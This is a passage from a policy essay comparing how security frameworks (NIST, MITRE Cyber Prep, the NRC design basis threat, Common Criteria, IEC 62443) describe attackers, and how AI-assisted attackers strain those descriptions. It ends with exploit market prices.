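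| Intent | Seeks to "usurp, disrupt, or deface" the organisation's cyber resources, with no concern about detection or about revealing its methods | Seeks to "undermine, severely impede, or destroy" a core function or the whole enterprise from inside its systems, and worries about revealing its methods only where that would hinder its goals |
| Targeting | "May or may not target any specific organizations or classes of organizations" | Uses reconnaissance and earlier attacks to pursue a particular organisation persistently, including its key employees, suppliers and partners |

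The capability levels are worded as vaguely as MITRE's. The only difference between Very Low and Low is that "very limited" becomes "limited".

Intent combines what the attacker wants with how careful it is, but caution doesn't rise steadily with the level. Attackers at the lowest two levels aren't concerned about detection, Moderate attackers are somewhat concerned, and High attackers are very concerned. Very High attackers care only if exposure could prevent them from finishing.

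NIST also gives each level a score from 0 to 10 and a range on a 100-point scale. Low is 2 (5 to 20), Moderate is 5 (21 to 79) and High is 8 (80 to 95). NIST calls such scales semi-quantitative, which means that the numbers don't keep their meaning outside the assessment. An attacker rated 8 is not four times as capable as one rated 2, and an 8 at one agency may not be equivalent to an 8 at another.

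The assessor uses the three grades to judge how likely an attack is. NIST defines the likelihood of occurrence as a "weighted factor based on a subjective analysis" of the probability that a given threat can exploit a given vulnerability. The threat-source scales include no formula for combining the three grades into one likelihood, so the assessor has to weigh them.

NIST's guide also lists many example attacks, each of which implicitly assumes some level of capability, intent and targeting. NIST lets an organisation drop an attack from consideration if it has identified no adversary with the necessary capability. An assessor who underrates every attacker's capability may therefore never consider some attacks.

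### MITRE's Cyber Prep

Cyber Prep, the MITRE scheme in which the extremist group scored 3, 5 and 4, uses the same three dimensions as NIST's guide, in nearly the same words. Deborah Bodeau, who co-wrote the Cyber Prep paper, also served on the working group for the guide. The two differ mainly in purpose, as an organisation using Cyber Prep chooses one overall threat level from 1 to 5 and prepares its security and management to match.

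Unlike NIST's guide, Cyber Prep lists typical actors for each level. Actor type alone doesn't determine the level, since terrorists appear at three levels depending on their described capability. Unqualified "terrorists" are at level 2, a "sophisticated terrorist group" is at level 3, and a "very sophisticated and capable" terrorist group is at level 5 with national militaries.

Bodeau and colleagues at MITRE note that organisations differ in how they treat an attacker with strong intent and close targeting but weak capability. Some assume the attacker will eventually acquire the capability, while others expect the future to resemble the past. The MITRE team encourages the first, more cautious assumption at higher levels of preparedness. AI gives organisations at lower levels a reason to adopt it too, because attackers can rent skill through AI faster than they can recruit skilled people.

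Mateski and colleagues' own matrix borrows no names, but it also has no levels for attackers with uneven traits, such as little capability but aggressive targeting. They accepted that Cyber Prep describes such attackers better. They defended the matrix by arguing that a short list of profiles makes the analyst's job easier, and that its advocates can claim intent and capability are correlated. That claim was more plausible when attackers had to build up skill over years of commitment. As capability becomes quicker and cheaper to get, the correlation weakens and the case for grading intent and capability separately grows stronger.

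### A worked example with NIST's scales

Suppose three people extort money from hospitals. They use public information to find hospitals that look able to pay, attack whichever of those are easy targets, and don't care whether anyone notices them. One hospital's assessor uses NIST's scales to grade their capability, intent and targeting, and gives them a Low, or 2, on each. The three then start using an AI model that lets them run several sophisticated attacks at once. The assessor raises their capability to High, or 8, and leaves intent and targeting at 2.

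1. In the hospital's register, the attackers remain an established group of outsiders. Only the capability entry changes.
2. The hospital reviews the attacks it had dropped because no adversary on its list could carry them out. If this group was the strongest on the list, the sophisticated and coordinated attacks now come back into the assessment.
3. The assessor estimates the likelihood of each attack again. Attacks that the group could already manage may become only a little more likely, because the group is no keener than before and no more interested in this hospital. The likelihood of the attacks that were beyond it rises most.
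4. If the hospital wants one overall grade, it needs a rule for combining the three scores.

Cyber Prep lets each organisation choose its own rule, and whether the change shows up depends on that choice. The figures below come from applying three possible rules to NIST's numbers.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2 (Low) | 8 (High) |
| Average score | 2 (Low) | 4 (closest to Moderate) |
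| Lowest score | 2 (Low) | 2 (Low) |

If the hospital used only the lowest of the three scores, it would record no change, even though the extortion group can now get through defences that used to stop it. If it used the highest, it would record the change, but it would also rate a foreign intelligence service with no interest in hospitals as High. Bodeau and colleagues expect an organisation to weight the scores the same way for all its adversaries, so the hospital can't use the highest score for the extortion group and the lowest for the intelligence service. It does better to keep the three scores separate and use capability alone to decide which attacks to consider.

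Assessors might also have disagreed about the new grade. NIST's description of High capability includes sophisticated expertise, significant resources and enough opportunities for several coordinated attacks. A three-person group with a model has gained expertise, but perhaps no more money or access. An assessor might therefore choose High based on what the group can now achieve, or Moderate based on what it owns.

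Keeping the targeting grade at Low is also a simplification. A Low attacker uses public information to target a class of organisations, and a Moderate one uses it to target particular organisations persistently. The two differ partly in how much effort they put in. A model that can research every hospital in a region might let the group study each victim closely, and two of the three grades would then rise.

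### Testing against each scale

The lowest tiers of the Defense Science Board's scale are easy to test against. The Pentagon's red teams, testers who play the attacker, invariably got into its networks with Tier I and II methods, using tools anyone could download. In exercises, small teams usually caused so much disruption so quickly that the organisers had to start again without the cyber attack. The Board could conclude from this that the same systems would do worse against a stronger opponent.

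The tiers build on each other, so a system that fails a Tier I test fails against attackers in every tier. Higher-tier attackers prefer the simplest method that will succeed, partly to hide among ordinary attacks and partly to keep their best techniques secret, so a defender who detects a simple attack can't conclude that the attacker is weak.

For Tiers III and IV, a tester can assume the attacker can exploit a vulnerability nobody has fixed and check how far an intruder would get. Tiers V and VI are much harder to imitate or rule out. Between 1976 and 1984, the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad received sixteen typewriters that Soviet intelligence had altered to transmit what staff typed. The Americans learned of this only through a friendly intelligence service. Even with the tip, about 25 National Security Agency engineers worked six days a week, and recovering the machines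 and finding the alteration took several months. Few organisations could run a test like that, and in 2013 the Defense Science Board reported that nobody had assessed most US nuclear systems from end to end against a Tier V or VI cyber attack.

Sandia's matrix could be the basis for a test specification. An organisation could hire tens of testers, give them a fixed period, and decide whether one of them starts with a staff login. The attributes don't cover the testers' tools, though, and ten testers with a strong AI model may get further than ten without one. An organisation comparing a test from 2012 with the same test today would need to record which AI tools the testers used.

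Nobody can hire a "Moderate adversary" in the same way. NIST's scales are better for deciding which attackers and attacks deserve attention, and so what to test. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise, and that their results depend on the subjectivity and quality of the data and on the people who carry them out.

When attackers use AI, Sandia's analysts can follow every rule and still assign the wrong level, because the rules exclude borrowed skill. NIST's assessors can get the right level if they grade the attacker afresh. But NIST's guide lists the threat sources from earlier assessments among the inputs to a new one, so an assessor in a hurry could carry an old "Low" forward for every individual outsider.

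The Defense Science Board's division between known, newly discovered and created vulnerabilities holds up best because it doesn't depend on who does the work. But AI could make the middle group less informative. In 2013, discovering a new vulnerability took expertise and funding, so a defender could infer a good deal about an attacker from the discovery alone. If a model can find simple unknown flaws in an afternoon, while obscure ones still take a professional team months, attackers of very different strength will all count as Tier III or above. Defenders would then also want to know how hard a vulnerability was to find.

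## How does nuclear security specify the attacker it must stop?

Nuclear regulators decide which attacker a plant must be able to stop, whereas a grading scale leaves that choice to each organisation. The regulators write down the attacker's attributes, called the design basis threat, and the plant's owner must show that its guards, barriers and alarms can stop such an attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979 and explains them as general descriptions of the attributes of potential adversaries. They are probably the longest-used definitions of an attacker by attributes instead of by name.

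### From threat assessment to design basis threat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises states on how to protect nuclear material. Its 2011 recommendations, INFCIRC/225/Rev.5, define a design basis threat as the attributes and characteristics of potential insiders or outsiders who might attempt theft or sabotage, and against whom a protection system is "designed and evaluated". The owner therefore builds the system, and the regulator tests it, against the same description of the attacker.

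The IAEA's guide to writing one, Nuclear Security Series No. 10-G (Rev. 1), dates from 2021. In outline, a state works through these steps:

1. Its agencies collect what they know about people and groups that might attack, including their motives, numbers, weapons and skills. The result is a threat assessment.
2. They set aside attackers who lack the intent or the capability for the kind of theft or sabotage in question.
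3. They turn what they know about the rest into one set of attributes that no longer refers to particular groups.
4. They adjust that set for policy reasons, such as cost, how cautious the state wants to be, and which threats the government will handle itself.
5. The regulator gives the result to plant owners as a requirement, and reviews it as threats change.

The first step names attackers, but the names are gone by the third. The method still depends on knowing what real groups can do. Intelligence agencies make that judgement and repeat it at each review, so plant owners don't have to guess what "terrorists" are capable of.

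### The attacker in the US rule

The American version is section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1), *Purpose and scope*. The text current to 16 July 2026 sets out two design basis threats with almost identical attributes. One is for sabotage that would release radiation, and the other is for theft of nuclear material in quantities that matter for weapons.

| Attribute | What the public rule tells a plant to expect |
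|---|---|
| Mode of attack | Violence, stealth or deception, by one group, several groups, groups together with individuals, or separate individuals, through one or more entry points |
| People | Well-trained and dedicated attackers with military skills, willing to kill or be killed, who know enough to find the equipment that matters |
| Inside help | Someone who passes on information, someone who takes an active part, or both |
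| Weapons and equipment | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy, incapacitating agents, and explosives that people can carry |
| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles for transport, and vehicle bombs on land or water, which attackers may combine with an assault |
| Other threats | "An internal threat" and "a cyber attack" |

This description includes willingness to die, although Sandia assumed in its matrix that small groups would seldom have it. It does not use the words "terrorist", "criminal" or "foreign state".

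The NRC defines the attacker by a list of attributes, so it can remove some of them for a particular kind of site. For example, it exempts some spent fuel stores from having to defend against a waterborne bomb but keeps the rest of the list. Removing one attribute from a single scale such as OC1–OC5 would require redefining a whole class.

The published rule gives no number of attackers, no full list of weapons and no size for the vehicle bomb. Plant owners receive those details, but the NRC withholds them from the public because they could help someone plan an attack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that this secrecy had made it hard for the NRC to calm public worries about security. The published rule alone is about as imprecise as NIST's "significant resources", but it works as a specification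 because the people who build and test the defences have the withheld details.

The cyber threat is the vaguest item and the one AI is most likely to change. The public rule describes the armed attackers' training and weapons in some detail, but not the skill, staff, time or tools behind "a cyber attack". A separate rule requires plants to protect their digital systems against cyber attacks "up to and including the design basis threat", which refers back to the first rule and so adds no detail about the attacker. Restricted documents may be more specific.

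### Acting out the attack

Once the attacker's attributes are written down, a mock adversary team can test a plant's defences against them. In a force-on-force exercise, the team attacks the plant within the limits of the design basis threat, and the guards try to stop it. If the guards fail, the plant has failed against an attacker that its licence requires it to stop, so the owner can't object that the testers were unrealistically strong. Beating a team weaker than the design basis threat wouldn't show that the plant meets the requirement.

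The NRC has run force-on-force inspections at power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After the 11 September 2001 attacks, it began running them every three years instead of every eight.

The exercises are good evidence only if the guards don't know what is coming. GAO staff watched three of them at two sites and saw a lapse in keeping one attack plan secret, which may have helped the guards do better. By November 2005 the NRC had inspected 20 of the 65 sites this way. It reported that the sites had generally performed well, but GAO thought it was too early to conclude that every site could defend itself.

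In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a plan for plant owners to take over the exercises from the NRC by 2028, while its staff observe. The NRC will still choose the target inside the plant, but owners will have a say in the planning and in some of the breaching. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that owners know their own plants better and that the scenarios will become more realistic. The NRC will also stop labelling results "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate", because it thinks the labels made both sides concentrate on winning.

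Guards may well learn more from an exercise that nobody scores. The drawback is that the NRC will no longer formally record whether the guards can stop the attacker, a yes-or-no question it can ask because the attacker is described in writing. Owners who help plan the mock attack will also find it harder to keep the plan from their guards.

Testing is about to matter more, because the NRC wants to drop many of its detailed instructions. Its proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would let owners decide how many armed responders they need, where the present rule requires at least ten. Owners could also rely on the police for part of the response, or for all of it with the commissioners' approval. But the proposal would also cut the required tactical drills from four a year to two, and require each member of a shift to join a full force-on-force exercise every three years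 instead of every year.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposed changes are meant only to save owners money. Savings are part of the aim, since the NRC estimates them at between $557 million and $1.01 billion for the industry over 30 years. The NRC says that plants would remain adequately protected because they would still have to stop the same attacker. That is a fair defence of removing detailed rules, but a weaker one when the changes also cut back the exercises that show whether a plant can stop that attacker.

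The proposal would also use the design basis attacker to decide which plants are exempt from most of the physical protection rule. A plant would be exempt if its owner's analysis showed that this attacker could not cause a release of radiation above a set dose, even if no guards or operators intervened. Underestimating the attacker, which today leaves a plant with too few guards, could under the proposal leave it with no guards at all.

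The rewrite was still a proposal in mid-July 2026, when the NRC extended the public comment period (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026).

### How the attributes changed after 2001

The NRC reviews the threat twice a year, but it has changed the attributes much less often, usually after an attack somewhere. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center was bombed and an intruder drove into a nuclear site, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 11 attacks, it increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and enlarged the bomb.

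According to GAO, trained analysts on the NRC staff followed intelligence reports on terrorism worldwide and used a screening tool to decide which capabilities to include. They based the new maximum number of attackers partly on the size of known terrorist cells. The September 11 hijackers had operated in several cells at once, but the NRC judged that several cells would not necessarily attack the same plant. The maximum therefore depends on an estimate of how particular groups organise themselves, even though it applies to attackers from any group.

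The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the NRC to consider 12 factors when it revised the design basis threat, including modern weapons, large explosive devices and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant works (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The NRC's proposed revision added boats and a wider range of land vehicles, described the insider more flexibly, and allowed for a vehicle bomb combined with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). All of these changes are in the current text. The final rule, NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, also turned the 2003 orders into requirements that apply generally.

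These revisions were expensive. The industry's trade body said security improvements after September 11 had cost more than $1.2 billion by 2006, or about $18 million a site.

Basing attributes on what attackers have already demonstrated keeps the definition from covering every imaginable threat, but it also means the definition lags behind attackers' abilities. For armed assault the lag is probably tolerable, because a group needs time to recruit and train people. Computer attackers can improve as soon as they get access to a better AI model, so revising the definition only after a demonstrated attack may be too late to protect the first plant attacked.

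### Who decides what is reasonable

GAO called the NRC's process in 2003 "generally logical and well defined". Most of the final attributes, including the number of attackers, matched what the threat analysts first recommended. GAO was concerned about those that did not match, and found two reasons for the differences.

The analysts had shown a draft to the nuclear industry and other interested parties, then dropped some of their own recommendations. Industry had objected to including certain weapons because they would be too expensive to defend against, or because only an enemy of the United States would use them. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of how reasonable the defences would be. GAO did not claim they were wrong, but concluded that having the same staff assess the threat and hear the industry's objections "created the appearance" that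 the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the result.

The commissioners then removed two weapons that the analysts thought attackers could plausibly use against a US plant. GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop. But the commissioners had written no criteria for "reasonable", such as a limit on cost, and NRC officials said that criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. Without criteria, nobody could check the decision or compare it with the next one.

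In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the report "shocking" and said that the industry was allowed to lobby NRC staff to lower standards. GAO's evidence shows that recommendations changed after industry objected, but not that the objections caused the changes. The NRC told GAO that it had since changed its process to further separate threat analysis from discussions with industry.

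The error was to combine two tasks that the IAEA's steps keep separate. The first three steps are for estimating what an attacker can do, and the fourth is for deciding how much of that the owner must stop. Both tasks are legitimate, but if the same people do them together, they can omit a weapon from the record because it is too costly to defend against, as though no attacker would have it.

### Enemies of the United States

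This capability-based system still makes one exception based on actor type. Under 10 CFR 50.13, an applicant for a reactor licence need not provide measures specifically to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". This wording dates from 1967 and appears in a December 2025 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*. The Code's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* still listed the section in July 2026. Section 52.10, in NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts*, sets the same limit for newer kinds of licence and design approval.

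NRC officials told GAO that the 1967 provision was a response to the possibility that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. The provision leaves such attacks to the government, which, unlike a guard force, has intelligence services and can threaten retaliation. A power company can't run an air defence system, and few people would want it to. Requiring every owner to prepare for a foreign military could also make reactors too expensive to build.

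The limit applies when the owner designs its protection. Guards don't have to determine an intruder's nationality before they respond, and barriers built to stop the design basis attacker will also obstruct a foreign agent. An actor category is therefore much easier to use at the design stage than during an attack, when the defender may not know who is responsible.

It is still unclear exactly whom the category covers. "Other person" could include a terrorist group, and the NRC might have used the phrase in 2003 to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda. Instead, it said that a private security force can't reasonably be expected to defend against every threat, and gave attacks from the air as an example. In practice, then, the NRC set the limit by capability, even though the rule describes it by identity.

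In its objection about weapons, the industry reasoned in the opposite direction. It took a weapon as a sign that the attacker was an enemy state, and therefore the government's responsibility. This reasoning holds only while no one else can get the weapon. Investigators used to infer who was behind an intrusion from its sophistication in the same way.

The NRC still makes a similar inference. In its 2026 proposal, it argues that the restrictions on handling sensitive plant security information do not fit the design basis threat's focus on "non-state actors". It would therefore let people discuss that information over commercially available encrypted systems and view it on networked computers with suitable controls. The NRC also cites other reasons, including advances in cybersecurity, and the controls may be adequate. But "non-state" is a weaker guide to a computer intruder's skill than it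 used to be.

An attacker can also fall between the two limits by exceeding the design basis threat without being an enemy government. GAO stressed that the design basis threat is the strongest terrorist attack that plants must be ready for, not the strongest one possible. The NRC coordinates with the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and state and local authorities on a joint response, but the plant's owner has no duty to build for such an attacker, and section 50.13 doesn't clearly make the government responsible for stopping one. AI is unlikely to make many armed groups strong enough to exceed the design basis threat, since a model can't supply trained people willing to die, but it could make computer intruders that capable much sooner.

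### Whether AI developers have the same backstop

Governments protect AI developers as they would any other company. Police can investigate a theft, intelligence agencies can warn a likely victim, and prosecutors can charge foreign hackers even if the hackers are never arrested. US nuclear rules describe in writing the attacker a company must stop and state which class of attackers the government must handle. No US rule appears to do the same for AI developers.

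RAND's scale also lacks this division, because it sets a security level for the developer to reach against every class of attack. A developer that follows the scale is therefore responsible even for the top class, which RAND thought no developer could yet withstand. A reactor owner, by contrast, can cite section 50.13 to limit its own responsibility.

Copying section 50.13 would not solve the problem for model weights, because the government's backstop for nuclear plants relies on the attack being physical. An assault on a reactor is obvious and happens in a known place that soldiers or police can reach. A foreign government that ordered one would expect retaliation. Someone in another country can steal model weights without anyone noticing for months, and no response can bring back every copy. States also spy on each other routinely and seldom treat it as an act of war. A government that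 wanted to protect weights from other states would have to help before the theft, for example by sharing intelligence, vetting staff or testing the developer's defences.

The NRC defines the attacker that reactor owners must stop, whereas AI developers mostly write their own definitions. GAO worried that the nuclear industry had influenced its regulator's view of the threat. A developer that defines its own attacker has even more influence, and it has a reason to choose an attacker it can already stop. The IAEA's order of work would help even without a regulator. Someone with access to intelligence could first describe what attackers can do, and the developer could then record separately which of those capabilities it will not defend against, and why.

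## How do product security standards score the effort an attack takes?

Evaluators at laboratories that certify products grade an attack by estimating how much time, skill and equipment it would take to break a particular product. They don't have to decide who might try. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products, expresses the effort in points. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, uses short verbal descriptions.

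### Attack potential in Common Criteria

To get a Common Criteria certificate, a developer writes down what the product protects and under what conditions. An accredited laboratory then checks these claims, looks for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. The developer chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, VAN.1 to VAN.5. At VAN.1 the laboratory mainly searches public sources for known weaknesses, and by VAN.5 it works methodically through the design documents.

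A product can pass even if the laboratory finds a vulnerability, as long as exploiting it takes more effort than the product must withstand at the chosen level. Evaluators measure that effort with a score called attack potential, using the method in their manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). They rate an attack on five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
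| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack can't work) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the vulnerability, developing a way to exploit it and carrying out the attack. Proficient people know how this type of product behaves, while experts also know the underlying algorithms and the techniques for defining new attacks. Knowledge of the product is rated by how closely the developer guards the information. The developer shares "restricted" information with other companies under non-disclosure agreements, and only a few individuals have "critical" information.

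The window of opportunity is the access an attack needs. Access is easy if the attacker needs the product for less than a day and uses fewer than ten copies, and difficult if the attack takes at least a month or at least a hundred copies. Anyone can easily get standard equipment, for example by downloading it. Bespoke equipment may have to be specially made, its distribution may be controlled, or it may be very expensive.

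| Total | Rating | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | VAN.5 |

One successful attack with too low a score is enough to fail the product, so the easiest attack that works decides the result.

The Common Criteria table has no row for the number of people. Several proficient people working together still count as "proficient", and "multiple experts" applies only when an attack needs expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. RAND's classes range from one person to a thousand, but in Common Criteria extra people affect the score mainly by making the attack quicker.

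### How AI lowers the score of an unchanged product

Suppose an attack takes an expert two months, using public information, standard equipment and unlimited access to the product. An AI model then lets a merely proficient attacker carry out the same attack in a week. These times are invented, but the points come from the table.

| Factor | Expert without AI | Proficient attacker with AI |
|---|---|---|
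| Elapsed time | 7 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 (enhanced-basic) | 4 (basic) |

At 13 points the product passes VAN.1 and VAN.2. At 4 it fails every level, although nobody has changed a line of its code.

Most of the drop comes from speed. If the AI model only made the expert faster, the total would be 7, which is still basic. If it only let a proficient attacker replace the expert, and the attack still took the full two months, the total would be 10, and the product would still pass VAN.2.

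The result also depends on who can get the model. The example treats it as standard equipment, which seems right for a model that anyone can use. A model that its developer offers only to selected customers would probably count as bespoke, because its distribution is controlled. That would add 7 points and bring the total to 11, so the product would pass VAN.2 again. If the developer later released the model to everyone, the total would go back to 4.

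Unlike Sandia's matrix, Common Criteria accounts for skill borrowed from others, because the evaluator assesses how much expertise the person carrying out the attack needs. The manual allows for freely distributed tools that take little expertise to use.

The defender has more control over knowledge of the product, because it can keep the design secret, but AI can weaken that protection too. IPA, Japan's certification body, notes in a guide for evaluators that one vulnerability may have several attack routes. An expert might obtain secret design information and develop an attack quickly, or reverse-engineer the product more slowly from public information. Suppose the first route takes a week and requires sensitive information, for a total of 14 points, and the second takes four months, for a total of 19. Both rate as moderate. If AI cuts the reverse engineering to two weeks, the second route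 drops to 8 points, and keeping the design secret no longer protects the product's rating.

AI can't shorten a delay that the product itself imposes. In the manual's example, a terminal accepts at most 60 guesses an hour at a code of four to six digits. With 5,026 possible four-digit codes, an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. That is a weak defence, but a better AI model wouldn't weaken it further. If the terminal required a random six-digit code, an attacker guessing at one terminal would need about 8,300 hours on average, which scores 19 points for time alone.

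### Certificates and out-of-date scores

IPA tells evaluators to use current information instead of relying on past evaluations, because new attack tools and faster hardware can lower the attack potential needed to exploit a vulnerability. In its examples, an attack that requires an expert to spend two weeks adapting a tool scores 12, while one that a proficient person can complete within a day using a downloaded, ready-made tool scores 3.

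Common Criteria has a similar rule for products built from components that laboratories have already evaluated. Evaluators needn't investigate a component's old public vulnerabilities again unless the attack potential needed to exploit them has clearly fallen, for instance because of "some new technology". AI models would qualify. But until someone recalculates the score, customers see the rating from the day of the evaluation. If the laboratory accepted a vulnerability and AI later makes it easier to exploit, customers may not find out, because nothing about it has to be made public.

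The point values predate capable AI models. IPA's guide to an earlier edition of the manual has the same values as the current edition for every grade it lists. Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for particular technologies. Evaluators already use different tables and values for smartcards, according to slides on the method from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips. The European Union's version is in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025).

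At the 2026 International Common Criteria Conference, the panel *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* covered how AI is changing evaluation, including the calculation of attack potential. *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology*, also at the conference, presented ISO/IEC 25959, a project to apply attack potential to deep learning products. That project treats AI as the target of attack, not as the attacker's tool.

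Evaluators are supposed to act as the attacker, so a laboratory that tests without AI may overestimate how long an attack takes. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that it has built and tested an AI-powered penetration testing pipeline. But ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria* (2026), which discusses laboratories' own use of AI, stresses that Common Criteria demands high reproducibility. Two laboratories with different models could reach different total scores for the same product, so they would have to agree on a model or at least report which one they used.

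### IEC 62443's four levels

IEC 62443 applies to the systems that run factories, power stations and similar plants. It has four security levels, plus a Level 0 with no requirements. The levels are abbreviated SL, like RAND's, but the two scales are unrelated. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* gives the wording of the lower levels, and *IEC 62443 Standard*, a summary by the equipment manufacturer Schneider Electric, covers all four.

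| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation, such as a mistake | Not applicable | None | None |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

Attackers at levels 3 and 4 have the same means and skills and differ only in resources and motivation. AI help with skills could therefore raise a level 2 attacker to roughly level 3, but wouldn't be enough to reach level 4.

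Most of the words in the table are relative. An attack is "simple" or "sophisticated" compared with other attacks of its time, and "low" and "moderate" resources have no figures attached. ISASecure, a certification programme for industrial products, observes that attackers' "means, resources, skills and motivation" have significantly increased. These four terms define the levels, so a moderately resourced attacker today may well be stronger than one was when the levels were new. The most stable term is the requirement for skills specific to industrial control systems, because it refers to a field of knowledge instead of a degree of ability. However, it is unclear whether an attacker meets that requirement if only the AI model they use has those skills.

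Suppose a lone attacker with little money and no knowledge of industrial plants gets an AI model to write a program tailored to one factory's equipment. One engineer might place the attack at level 3 because the program does something sophisticated, while another might place it at level 2 because anyone with the model could produce it. If the attack is level 3, a factory built to level 2 has no duty to stop it. If it is level 2, the factory does have that duty, but its protections may not be adequate. IEC, which publishes the standard, explains that each level corresponds to a set of countermeasures. That set stays the same until a committee revises it, so the factory could keep its level 2 label in either case.

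The same advance in AI would lower an attack's score in Common Criteria, but in IEC 62443 it changes what the standard's terms mean, and readers may not notice.

Companies that explain the levels often add the types of attacker that the official wording leaves out, and they disagree about which types belong where:

- Schneider Electric puts cybercrime at level 2, hacktivists and terrorists at level 3, and nation states at level 4.
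- PLCnext, documentation for an industrial control platform, describes level 3 attackers as experts, including companies, who attack for profit, and level 4 attackers as government organisations.
- OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, puts organised crime at level 3 and nation states at level 4.

A plant owner worried about a criminal gang would choose level 2 using Schneider Electric's table but level 3 using the teaching notes. All three sources link level 4 to governments, but the teaching notes also list zero-day exploits and custom malware at that level. If AI lets a small group produce both, the group would have level 4 tools without level 4 resources.

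### What the scores leave out

Rating the attack requires no intelligence about attackers. A laboratory can measure the effort in-house, and a Common Criteria score can reflect an improvement in AI before anyone knows which groups are using it.

The drawback of the Common Criteria score is that it doesn't show whether anyone wants to attack. The Common Criteria manual defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but its table has no points for motivation. The manual says motivation is a poor guide to the probability of an attack except at the extremes, and it leaves the developer to consider motivation when choosing a level. IEC 62443 does include motivation but ties it to resources, so it has no obvious level for a determined attacker with little money. Neither scheme measures resources in money, although Common Criteria gives extra points for very expensive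 equipment.

A single total also hides how much easier an attack becomes once someone has worked it out. An attack that took months to devise may take an hour to repeat after it is published. Evaluators of hardware "security boxes" therefore score the effort of devising an attack separately from the effort of repeating it after publication, as JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* explains. Common Criteria dropped this distinction from its general method in version 3.1. The distinction is useful for judging AI, which might make an attack much easier to devise without making its physical steps any easier to repeat.

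The general table also stops too low to describe the strongest attackers. An attack that takes one expert more than six months scores 19 for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 25 is rated "beyond high". A product whose easiest attack is this hard can pass at VAN.5, the top level. Yet seven months of one expert's work is far less than RAND's OC3 team of ten can do in several months, and it is trivial for an intelligence service. If AI reduced the expert's work to a month, the total would fall to 10, and the product would pass only the two lowest levels.

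## Can exploit prices and attack costs measure an adversary's resources?

Money would give defenders a single unit for comparing attackers. If the cheapest way into a system costs $100,000, a company can rule out anyone with less to spend, without deciding whether they are criminals, activists or spies. On this view, the cost of the cheapest successful attack measures how secure a system is.

The idea of measuring a product's strength by the market price of a new vulnerability comes from the economics of information security, a field that took shape in the early 2000s. If a vendor offers $50,000 for a flaw in its product and nobody claims the money, finding a flaw probably costs more than that. If ten people claim it within a week, finding one costs less.

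Attempts can fail, so the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of working. An attempt that costs $1,000 and works one time in ten costs $10,000 per success on average. Most systems have many ways in, and a system's price is the lowest expected cost among them.

### What buyers offer

Software vendors run bug bounties, which pay researchers to report vulnerabilities so the vendor can fix them. Exploit brokers buy vulnerabilities that stay secret and sell them to governments and other customers. Sellers on criminal forums offer exploits and access, such as a working login to a company's network.

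Brokers' published lists give the most detailed prices. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiles several of them as they stood in early 2026, including one from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs its own bounty programme and Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack fully updated products for prizes.

| Target | Crowdfense offers | Pwn2Own has paid or offered |
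|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full takeover with no action by the user | $5 million to $7 million | $250,000 for a phone (2023) |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full takeover | $1.5 million | $85,000 to $200,000 for a browser (2024) |
| Virtual machine software, escape to the host computer | $500,000 | $150,000 to $250,000 (2024) |
| Cisco or Fortinet corporate firewall or router | $100,000 | Not in the contest |
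| Home or small-office router | $50,000 | $3,000 to $25,000 (2024) |

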